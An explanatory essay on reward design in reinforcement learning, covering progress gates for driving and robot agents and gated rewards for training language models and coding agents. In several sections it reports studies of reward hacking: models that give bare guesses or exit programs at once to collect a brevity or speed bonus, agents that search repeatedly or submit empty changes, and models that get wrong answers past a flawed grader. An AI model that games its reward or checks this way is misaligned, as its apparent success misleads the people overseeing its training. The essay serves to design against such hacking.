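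Rewards for good form can also discourage detours. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded following rules of thumb, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. They point out that a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A robot that has to back out of a dead end has the same problem as the Sonic player who has to go left, because a gate that opens only on new best progress stays closed until the robot has regained the lost ground. Signed progress increments are no better, because the penalty for retreating comes immediately, while the reward for regaining that distance comes later and is discounted.

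Measuring distance along the route helps here too, but only once the robot knows about the dead end, and discovering it distorts the reward. Suppose the map shows 3 metres to the goal until the robot sees a wall, and the shortest remaining path turns out to be 20 metres. With signed increments, the robot loses 17 when it sees the wall, while with new best progress it earns nothing until it has travelled 17 metres. The designer can fix both problems by giving no reward or penalty for the jump and measuring progress from the new distance. This reset should apply only to lasting changes in the map. If it also happens when a person briefly blocks a corridor, the robot can earn reward for the same few metres repeatedly.

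A robot searching for an object has no distance to measure. One option is to measure progress by the floor area it sees for the first time. The building's floor area limits the total reward, and looking at the same room twice earns nothing. The total reward for seeing new areas should be smaller than the reward for finding the object, or the robot may put off finding it until it has looked everywhere else.

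### Allowing a wait without rewarding it

Keeping the gate open during required stops avoids punishing the agent for waiting, but it can encourage the agent to seek more of these stops. Policies trained on the Roach reward, for example, learned to wait at green lights.

A made-up example shows why this mostly affected beginners. Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30. A car earns 1 per step for driving or for waiting at red, and 0 for waiting at green. With γ = 0.99 and 10 steps per second, a car that arrives at the start of a green phase and stays forever has a return of about 35, while a car that drives without crashing has a return of 100. But if crashes end the episode and a beginner crashes on average more than once every 5.4 seconds, driving has a lower return than staying at the light.

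A safer rule is to give zero reward during a required stop and suspend discounting until it ends. Waiting at the 30-second light then neither lowers nor raises the car's return, so the car has no incentive to run the light or to seek out red ones. Discounting resumes when the light turns green, which gives the car an incentive to set off promptly. The conditions for a required stop should depend on the road and not on the agent's behaviour. For example, the light must be red and the car must be close to the line, so a car parked 200 metres away does not qualify.

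*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) handles red lights by placing a virtual stationary vehicle of zero length at the stop line and removing it when the light turns green. The agent can then stop for the light as it would for a queue of traffic. A progress gate could use the same virtual vehicle and compare the car's movement with the free road ahead.

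The designer can divide the agent's progress by the progress that was possible at the time. nuPlan uses a human driver's recorded progress to estimate what was possible. The CARLA Leaderboard penalises a car for being much slower than nearby vehicles, so a car in a traffic jam is not penalised. But this comparison still penalises cautious driving. PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner that outscored CaRL, averaged 12.5 kilometres per hour against CaRL's 16.4 and had about four and a half times as many minimum-speed infractions.

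Bench2Drive's own protocol takes these infractions out of the driving score and reports efficiency separately. It also relaxes the time limit. One driving model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 73.86 under this protocol and 65.89 under the usual CARLA rules, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

Nearby traffic is also an imperfect standard, because the agent can influence it. A car that blocks a single-lane road slows down everyone behind it, and if the measure compares its speed with theirs, the car no longer looks slow.

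A longer window works without any list of permitted stops. If the gate depends on average progress over the last 2 minutes, a 30-second wait lowers the average only to 0.75. But a car that idles for no reason gets the same allowance. With a linear gate, idling for a quarter of the time lowers the gate by a quarter, which is probably acceptable, but a hard threshold at 0.5 lets the car idle for half the time without lowering the gate at all.

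Time limits need the same care. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) ends a CARLA training episode if the car stays below 1 kilometre per hour for 10 seconds. On a route with 30-second red lights, that rule would end the episode during a legal stop. When Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt another planner, Think2Drive, for comparison, they allowed 100 seconds, long enough for most lights. However, the car could reset that clock by exceeding 0.1 metres per second once.

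A time limit on the whole episode can also penalise waiting. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives the car enough time to drive the route at 5 metres per second. A 600-metre route gets 120 seconds, and one 30-second red light uses a quarter of that. When time runs out, however, the training algorithm treats the episode as interrupted rather than finished and still counts an estimate of the reward the car would have earned afterwards, so a car that has waited properly does not learn that the rest of its route was worth nothing.

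## Gating the rewards of language models on verified progress

A language model can also collect reward without making progress on its task. It may run searches it doesn't need, guess an answer because short answers earn a bonus, or take many well-formed steps that bring it no closer to a solution. The equivalent of a progress gate is a check that the work is correct, or at least further along than before. GR3, H²R and SCOPE-RL all make the reward for brevity or good reasoning depend on such a check. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens without one.

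### Why a sum drifts towards the easier reward

Their analysis uses two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward R_P is for the task itself, such as a correct answer. The auxiliary reward R_A is for something easier, such as a short answer. For a given prompt, the model has three options:

- It can do nothing useful and earn neither reward.
- It can go for the easy reward. It then always earns R_A, and also earns R_P with probability η.
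- It can try to solve the task. It then earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns R_P alone with probability ρ, and nothing the rest of the time.

A rule for combining the rewards is symmetric if swapping them makes no difference, as with a sum or an average. Li and colleagues prove that, under any such rule, GRPO ends up choosing the easy option every time, even if the model starts out mostly trying to solve the task. The theorem assumes the following:

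- The combined reward never falls when one of the rewards rises, and one success earns more than none.
- η and ρ are both below 1.
- GRPO compares at least two responses per prompt.
- Each update equals its average value, with no randomness from sampling and none of the usual limits on how far the model can change.

The easy option wins because its expected reward is higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (f(1,0) − f(0,0))

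where f(1,0) is the combined reward for one success and f(0,0) is the combined reward for none. Suppose the designer averages the two rewards, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Trying to solve the task gives a correct answer 91 percent of the time and earns 0.505 on average. The easy option gives a correct answer 10 percent of the time and earns 0.55. Training gives up 81 percentage points of accuracy for 0.045 of reward.

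Li and colleagues calculated how training would unfold in this case for a model that starts by trying to solve the task 45 percent of the time and taking the easy option 5 percent of the time. At first the model tries to solve the task more often, so a designer who checked early would see only improvement. Then it switches, and after about 10,000 updates it takes the easy option 99 percent of the time.

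The theorem describes where training ends but not how long it takes to get there. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the switch took about a million updates from one starting point, whereas the team's real training runs lasted 500. The analysis also keeps ρ fixed, although training normally makes a model better at its task. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction in which a summed reward pushes training than of what a particular run will do.

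### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, multiplies everything by the primary reward:

reward = R_P × (1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

The weight λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ = 1, which they used in their main experiments, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. In the example above, trying to solve the task still earns 0.505, but the easy option now earns only 0.10. They prove that, under the same kind of assumptions, training now settles on solving the task whenever λ and ρ are both above zero.

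They tested this on hard maths problems, with an auxiliary reward for responses under 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
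| Average of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Paid only if correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the average, the model stopped working through problems and wrote a bare guess. With the gate, its responses were 44 percent shorter than with correctness alone, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 50.3 to 43.8 percent and pass@4 fell by about 5 points. The choice of λ mattered little. On a smaller model, values from 0.25 to 4 all gave accuracies between 25 and 28 percent.

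The gate didn't prevent short wrong answers, which rose from about 8 percent of responses under correctness alone to 37 percent under the gate. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the model lost no reward by keeping its wrong answers short. This saves tokens on problems the model can't solve, but it could probably have solved some of the others with more work, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

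A second set of experiments rewarded Python programs for running fast. One version gave a bonus to programs that finished within 60 milliseconds. The other set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet. Rewarding correctness alone gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.593. Averaging the rewards lowered this to 0.350 in the first version and 0.108 in the second, where 91 percent of programs exited immediately. The gated reward gave 0.595 and 0.585, and in the first version it also made programs about 11 percent faster than rewarding correctness alone did.

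The gate's advantage was much smaller in one setting. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, earned a brevity bonus for maths responses under 128 tokens. Its single-attempt accuracy was 76.6 percent when it was rewarded for correctness alone and 62.7 percent with the gate. Several ungated methods scored between 55 and 62 percent, because the model learned to fit some reasoning into 128 tokens instead of guessing. A gate helps most when the easy reward and the task require very different behaviour.

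### Why smaller weights and a stricter rule failed

A simpler idea is to keep the sum and give the auxiliary reward a low weight. Li and colleagues tried this with an auxiliary reward for any negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer. They tested weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 2 to 3 percent, compared with 31 percent for the gated reward.

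The weight has so little effect because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and two are negative. With a weight of 0.1, those two earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each negative answer gets a score of 0.075/0.043, or about 1.73. With a weight of 0.001, the score is still 1.73.

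The weight therefore matters only in groups with at least one correct answer. Before training, 6.8 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were correct. At that rate, 57 percent of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, even if every problem were equally hard.

In the paper's simplified analysis, leaving out the division makes a low auxiliary weight safe as long as its ratio to the primary weight is below ρ. But one ratio would then have to work for the hardest prompt in the training set. Whether a weight is safe also depends on the model and the reward. With a weight of 0.1, the negative-answer bonus was harmless for Qwen3-4B, giving a pass@4 of 0.616, but the brevity bonus made the model collapse.

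A stricter rule, which gives credit only when a response earns both rewards and none for the easy reward alone, also failed. With the negative-answer bonus, a response could earn credit on only about 5 percent of problems. Qwen3-1.7B reached a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 when rewarded for correctness alone. Qwen3-4B fell to 0.051 and gave negative answers 76 percent of the time.

With the brevity bonus, the stricter rule led to nine-token guesses in both models. A likely reason is the cold start. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 4.9 percent of the time, but only 0.3 percent of its responses were both correct and short. The rule gave no reward for about 94 percent of its correct answers, so a lucky guess was one of the few ways to get any reward. The gated reward gives half the reward for a long correct answer, which encourages the model to learn to solve problems before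 it learns to be brief.

### Choosing which reward controls the gate

A designer usually knows which reward represents the task. When this is unclear, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy's outputs drift from the original model's. The reward that causes the least drift controls the gate. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut pushes the model towards strange outputs, such as the same negative number every time. In their maths and programming tests, the auxiliary rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as the correctness reward, so the method picked correctness every time.

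The method assumes that at least one of the rewards has no such shortcut, and the extra runs take computing time. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward measures what the designer wants. Their approach requires a single primary reward, and their proofs cover only two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The gate still worked well in one experiment with three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), where Qwen3-4B kept an accuracy of 45 percent, compared with 2 percent when the rewards were summed.

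### Software agents that kept searching

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, applied a gate to agents that fix bugs in software over many turns. The outcome reward for an attempt was:

- −2 if the agent never submitted its work
- −1 if it submitted without changing any code
- 0 if its change failed the tests
- 10 if its change passed

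The agent could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for writing its command in the right format, using a tool without errors and choosing a suitable tool. Under their rule, Gated Reward Accumulation, these small rewards count only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. They set the threshold at 0, so the agent had to submit some change to the code. (Their printed formula would also exclude changes that fail the tests, but their description of the method doesn't.)

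The agent had at most 15 turns. If the small rewards are added without the gate, an agent that runs a harmless search on every turn and never submits earns −2 + 15 × 0.4 = 4. An agent that submits a failed fix on its fifth turn earns 5 × 0.4 = 2. With the gate, the searching agent earns −2 and the submitting agent still earns 2.

Without the gate, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to behave much like the searching agent, running the text-search command "grep" over and over until it had no turns left. Its total reward kept rising during training while its outcome reward fell. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

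| Training | Submitted | Submitted a change | Solved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate stopped the endless searching, but the model didn't get any better at fixing software. Its success rate of 0.2 percent amounts to one issue in 500. After 75 steps with the gate, the agent submitted without changing anything in 71 percent of its attempts, up from 28 percent before training. An empty submission is much easier than writing a fix, and its reward of −1 is better than −2. The gate didn't cover the outcome reward, so the agent could still stall by submitting nothing.

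Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold for counting the small rewards. When these rewards always counted, the submission rate fell to zero after 75 steps. When they counted only for a complete fix, the agent improved more slowly than when they counted for any submission, which is another instance of the cold-start problem.

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tried Gated Reward Accumulation on a model that already solved 53.6 percent of the same issues. The model reached 57.9 percent, compared with 58.2 percent when trained on the outcome alone. The gate seems to have kept the small rewards from doing harm, but it didn't make them useful.

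### Searching too much and too little

A gate can also encourage an agent to use its tools without encouraging it to overuse them. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it decides. Its reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

R_EM is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, R_tool rewards the choice of a suitable search tool, and λ is 0.5. The sign of R_EM is 1 when R_EM is above zero and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with a suitable tool therefore earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

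When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the model could earn reward for using the right tool even when its verdict was wrong, and it searched excessively in both training and testing. When they removed the tool reward and rewarded only correct verdicts, the model avoided searching, relied on its internal knowledge and judged less accurately. They show this with training curves and don't give final accuracies for these two versions. Doubling λ made no statistically significant difference.

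A model that picks between two answers at random passes this gate half the time. If it also makes a needless search with the right tool, the gate cuts its average reward for the search from 0.5 to 0.25, which reduces the incentive to search needlessly but doesn't remove it. A question with more possible answers would make the gate stronger.

### Measuring progress on long tasks

A gate that opens only for a finished result makes the cold start severe on a long task. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92 percent chance of containing no success. The designer then needs a measure of partial progress that the model can't easily fake.

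Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, built 1,170 computer tasks with such a measure. In one task, an agent has to turn six months of messy shop records into a clean database. A program first creates the correct data and then damages it, so it knows what every stage of the repair should look like. The agent's progress is

Φ = Σ wᵥ × c̃ᵥ

Each stage v has a weight wᵥ, and the weights add up to 1. The score c̃ᵥ is the lowest of the scores for that stage and all the stages it depends on, so early stages gate later ones. Suppose cleaning the records has a weight of 0.3, loading them has 0.4 and writing a summary has 0.3, and each stage depends on the one before. An agent that cleans half the records, loads none and copies a perfect summary from somewhere would score 0.15 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.45 under a plain weighted sum, but 0.15 when the weights are applied to c̃ᵥ instead.

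Every task had to pass a set of tests before the team used it. Fourteen ways of gaming the task had to score exactly zero on both the progress measure and the final check. These methods included handing in empty files, copying the input and writing a minimal file in the right format. Undoing finished work had to lower the score. The progress measure and the final check also had to use separate code, so that a bug in one wouldn't affect the other.

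An attempt then earns 1 for passing the final check, plus 0.25 × Φ for the final state of the agent's work. A failed attempt can earn at most 0.25, while a successful one earns 1.25. The model receives the progress reward as a series of changes in Φ, which add up to the final value. Unlike potential-based shaping, this deliberately changes the objective, because the agent keeps the reward for partial work at the end.

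Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the level of Φ on every turn. Attempts became longer, and more of them filled the model's context window before the agent submitted anything. The agent could keep earning reward without advancing, like the robots that stopped at "good-enough" states.

In this comparison, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.29 whether it was rewarded for changes in Φ or for the level of Φ, and 0.25 when it was rewarded only for the final check. Given five attempts per task, it solved 11 percent of tasks with the reward for changes and 6 percent with the reward for the level. That difference is only about one task because the test set is so small, so the evidence on stalling is more convincing than the evidence on solving tasks.

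Cui and colleagues measure progress in real software projects, where nobody has a complete record of every correct stage. They use the project's tests instead. If p is the share of target tests that the agent has fixed, and b is the share of previously working tests that it has broken, the test score is

Φ_test = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

where [b > 0] is 1 if the agent has broken anything and 0 otherwise. A second score measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read. Each file keeps its highest score so far, so reading it again earns nothing. The total is 0.2 times the test score plus 0.05 times the file score, and the reward for each action is the change in that total.

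An agent that breaks 10 percent of the working tests lowers its test score by 0.15 and loses 0.03 of reward. When it repairs them, it gets the 0.03 back, so it gains nothing by creating bugs to fix. The method also passes a discounted fifth of later rewards back to earlier actions. If the agent repairs the damage on its next turn, the reward for the action that caused the damage rises by 0.0054, from -0.03 to -0.0246.

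For agents that build a whole project from scratch, the team weakened this protection. The reward counts the tests that each action fixes or breaks, but caps the count at 3 fixed or 6 broken. An agent that breaks 12 tests at once is penalised for only 6. If it then repairs them 3 at a time, it gets credit for all 12. At 0.1 per test, breaking and repairing them earns a net 0.6. The destructive action still has a negative score, which should discourage it, and Cui and colleagues don't report any agent doing this. Scaling down every change by the same factor, instead of capping the count, would avoid the problem.

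On SWE-bench Verified, their method solved 63.8 percent of issues, compared with 58.2 percent for training on the outcome alone. It also took an average of 82 turns instead of 114. Without the test score, the result dropped to 60.7 percent, and without the file score, to 62.0 percent. To save time, the team ran the tests after every edit on a copy of the project while the agent kept working. This added about 2 seconds to attempts in which the model spent more than 5 minutes generating text.

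Neither of these progress rewards is gated, and failed attempts still receive them for the progress made. They are fairly safe to leave ungated because they measure progress on the task itself and are small compared with the reward for finishing. When Cui and colleagues raised the weights too far, performance fell.

### When the check can be fooled

A gate treats a wrong answer that passes the check the same as a correct one. Suppose a grading program has a bug and accepts every negative number as correct. With Trust-Anchored Gating, λ = 1 and a bonus for brevity, a model that answers "−1" to every problem gets the full reward of 1 each time, while a correct solution of 300 tokens gets 0.5.

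Graders with such flaws are a practical problem. The negative-answer reward in the maths experiments comes from a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues on models that get wrong answers past a grader. In CriticHack, also from 2026, a flawed progress score rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

Language models that act as judges can be even less reliable. Hu and colleagues tested several on pairs of medical answers, where the better answer had been written with a source document and the worse one without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better answer 36 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 33 percent, while guessing would have scored 50 percent. A gate based on either judge would have rewarded the unsupported answer more often than the supported one. These are 2025 models, and no person checked that each supported answer was better, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.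 With training and search tools, the team's own 7-billion-parameter judge reached 91 percent on the same test.

A check works better if it relies on information that the agent can't see. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write the final checks using only the files available to the agent. Training then had to discard 88 percent of its groups of attempts, and the resulting model scored 0.24, slightly below its score of 0.25 before training. A model trained with checks based on the hidden correct data, but still without a reward for partial progress, scored 0.25. The better checks made training less wasteful, but the model improved only when it also received the progress reward.

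Designers can also test a check on results that they know are wrong. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that involve several services, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a restaurant that fit together. A task counts as complete only if it passes every rule, and the rules examine the actual bookings as well as the output of the agent's tools. The team tests the rules on faulty results, such as a missing booking or an incorrect value, to make sure the rules reject them. It keeps a task only if a reference solution passes and at least two out of five attempts by an agent succeed. This filtering also makes a cold start less likely.

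These tests cover only the mistakes and tricks that the designers thought of. TEV's tasks resist fourteen kinds of gaming, but each training step involves 192 attempts, so the model has many chances to find another kind.

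## Testing a gated reward before and during training

A designer can test a reward in minutes, before training an agent on it. The designer can use the formula to compute the return for any sequence of states and actions, including one scripted by hand. If a script that drives in circles gets a higher return than one that finishes the task, the reward is wrong.

Knox and colleagues made comparisons like this in their review of reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the 19 papers closely and could estimate returns for nine. They imagined one car that stays parked and another that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

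For a stricter test, they calculated the indifference point between parking and driving. If G is the return of a drive and p is the probability of arriving safely, that point is where

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Suppose arriving earns 10, parking earns 0 and crashing earns −40. Then p = 0.8, which means four safe trips for every crash. On a 10-kilometre route, counting the half trip before the crash, the reward would favour driving over parking for any car that crashes less than once every 45 kilometres. By the same calculation, none of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

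All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked right. That process probably catches the most obvious loopholes, but each attempt requires a training run.

### Scripting nine behaviours

For a gated reward, a designer can do the following before training:

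1. Write a short script for each of nine behaviours: parking, spinning on the spot, driving in a tight loop, driving in a loop wider than the gate's window, rocking back and forth, driving part of the way and stopping, waiting at a required stop, taking a necessary detour, and completing the task on a clear road.
2. Ask someone to rank the behaviours before seeing any returns. Ties are fine.
3. Calculate each script's return, both without discounting and with the γ that training will use.
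4. Compare the rankings, starting with the script that has the highest return, because training will push the agent towards it.
5. Fix one fault at a time, and recalculate every row after each fix.

Take a delivery robot that has to travel 200 metres at a target speed of 1 metre per second. An episode ends when it arrives or after 1,000 seconds. Each second it earns

r = (0.05 + 0.95p) × (speed + smoothness)

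The gate has a floor of 0.05 to help beginners. Speed is 1 at the target speed and 0 at a standstill. Smoothness is 1 for a stationary robot, 0.9 for steady driving, 0.7 for spinning or a tight loop, and 0.5 for rocking. In the designer's first version, p is the robot's net displacement over the last 10 seconds, divided by the distance it would cover in that time at its target speed. (In the first 10 seconds, the window starts at the beginning of the episode.)

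The wait and the detour each need a separate version of the road. In the first version, a signal halfway along holds the robot for 30 seconds. In the second, a closure forces the robot to start by driving away from its goal, on a planned route of 280 metres. The person ranks all three arrivals equally because the robot did what each road required.

| Script | Person's rank | Return, window measure | Return, new best progress |
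|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task on a clear road | 1 | 380 | 380 |
| Waits at the signal, then arrives | 1 | 377 | 382 |
| Takes the detour and arrives | 1 | 522 | 532 |
| Drives 100 m, then stops | 2 | 240 | 235 |
| Parks | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Spins on the spot | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Tight loop, radius 0.5 m | 3 | 176 | 86 |
| Wide loop, radius 30 m | 3 | 1,892 | 149 |
| Rocks 1 m forward and back | 3 | 78 | 76 |

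With the window measure, eight of the nine scripts are in an acceptable order, but the wide loop earns almost five times as much as completing the task. The robot turns so little in 10 seconds that the gate stays open.

To fix this, the designer changes p to count only progress past the furthest point the robot has reached on the planned route, measured each second as a fraction of the target speed. The wide loop now opens the gate fully only at the start, while it takes the robot up to 30 metres along the road. Its return falls to 149, and all nine scripts are in the right order. Recalculating the other rows matters because a fix for one script can break the result for another. For example, measuring progress by straight-line distance to the goal would have cut the detour's reward.

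The order of these nine scripts also holds with γ = 0.99 per second, although completing the task is then worth about 165 and stopping halfway about 122. A tenth script, in which the robot ignores the signal and drives on, earns 380 without discounting, slightly less than waiting. With discounting, it earns 165, more than the 154 for waiting. The reward doesn't penalise ignoring the signal, so the designer has to add a penalty or end the episode when it happens. It helps to test every required wait or detour alongside the shortcut that an agent might take instead.

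### Scoring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of comparison into a number, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If neither ranking has ties among the pairs compared, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the opposite order on every pair. The person in the example has a preference in 23 pairs of scripts. The window measure gets 19 right and 4 wrong, for a score of 15/23, or 0.65, and the repaired reward scores 1. An agent trained on the reward that scored 0.65 could learn to circle for the whole episode, so the score is better for comparing candidate rewards than for approving one.

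In one study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards 93 percent of the time when they saw the score and 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20 percent if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tuning was still slow, and designers changed the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

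The choice of trajectories matters more than their number. In a small grid world, scores based on 12 varied trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. But if all the trajectories come from one part of the task, the score can miss faults elsewhere.

For a language model, the scripts are wrong answers that the check should reject, like TEV's fourteen ways of gaming a task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines the tests that decide whether a model has fixed a software bug. In one training set, 19.4 percent of 873 recorded attempts passed their tests even though the patch behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9 percent of the new tests failed on the correct patch. Repaired tests therefore need checking too, and the correct solution belongs in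 the table for the same reason as the scripts that complete the task.

### Retesting after a change of algorithm or discount factor

Scripted returns depend on γ but not on the learning algorithm, so they can't show whether a particular algorithm will learn from the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well rewards carry over from one training setup to another in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the true measure of success is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

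They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, with a simple algorithm called Q-learning. They then ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure, and repeated this with different settings. The rankings barely agreed, so a reward that worked well with one setting did not reliably work well with another. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, 0.04 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. In one case, agents trained on the same reward spent about seven times as many steps fed with γ = 0.8 as with γ = 0.99.

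Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents averaged about 139,000 fed steps over training using the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 using A2C.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. More than half of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in some layouts. Usually, they had rated how good each state was and forgotten that rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

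That is stalling, and testing a scripted policy that only drinks would have revealed it. The evidence comes from one small grid world, and the correlations may be higher elsewhere. Still, recalculating the table after changing γ takes almost no effort. After changing the algorithm, the designer needs to do at least a short training run and should not assume that weights tuned for the old algorithm still work.

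### What to log during training

The total reward can rise for good or bad reasons, so a designer should record at least four other things:

- every factor and term separately, along with their product
- the share of steps on which the gate is open, for example above 0.5
- net displacement and distance travelled over the whole episode
- a measure of the task that is not part of the reward, such as the share of episodes in which the robot arrives

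The product needs its own log because its average can't be worked out from the separate averages of its factors. If the gate is open on half of the steps and posture is good on half, the average product could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how often the two coincide.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The gate is almost always closed, and nothing improves | Cold start: the gate is too steep, or a beginner can't reach it |
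| The gate is often open, distance is high, net displacement is low | Circling or rocking satisfies the progress measure |
| The gate is often open, but the agent hardly moves | The measure treats standing still as progress, or allows too many stops |
| The gate is mostly closed, but reward keeps rising | The floor is too high, or a term outside the gate pays for idling |
| Progress is good at first, then stops before the goal | Later penalties make stopping worthwhile, or idling near the goal pays |
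| The gate is open and progress is good, but the product is near zero | One quality or penalty factor is cancelling the rest |
| Reward and measured progress rise, but the task measure doesn't | The agent has found a way to fool the progress measure or the check |
| Violations cluster at signals and junctions | The reward makes necessary waiting too expensive |

These patterns are clues that the designer needs to confirm with video. For example, a delivery round that ends where it began also has low net displacement. Running the nine scripts through the same logging code shows the designer what each fault looks like in the logs for a particular task. The logs can cover a much longer period than the gate's window, so they reveal loops that the gate misses.

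When a trained agent does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the recorded behaviour, then changing the recording just enough to remove the fault and estimating the return again. If the faulty version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. If it earns less, the agent may not have learned properly, and changing the reward could make matters worse.

### Automating the loop

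*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5, a model that can read images and text, to do much of this work. The model divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards as code. After a simulated robot has trained on each candidate, the model looks at frames from the robot's attempts alongside a log of every reward term, and scores each subtask as a success, partial success or failure. The researchers prompt it to look for gates that block the learning signal, terms that outweigh others, and rewards that are too small or have levelled off. It then revises the best candidate, and the cycle runs five times.

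In one task, a robot arm had to plug in a charger, but it carried the charger to the socket and hovered there until time ran out. The model found that the reward for being close had levelled off, so pushing the charger in earned little more. It added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre, gated by a firm grip and correct alignment. In another task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. The model multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores.

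The table compares the method with Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical statistics, and with the rewards that came with the benchmarks. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged from video how well each robot followed its instructions.

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: instructions followed | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: instructions followed | Humanoid tasks: success |
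|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Most of the improvement came from watching the robot. Adding this step to a version of Eureka raised the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82 on the charger and package tasks. In the package task, the humanoid succeeded early on but scored only 0.30 for following instructions, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would have stopped too soon.

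Neither the method nor the alternatives ever got a humanoid through a door. On a basketball task, the method scored a perfect 1.00 for following instructions but had a success rate of 0. Lee and colleagues found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. The judge's score evidently didn't reflect this, which is a good reason to keep a task measure that doesn't depend on a model. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge video better. The search also takes a lot of compute, at 240 to 360 GPU-hours for each humanoid task.

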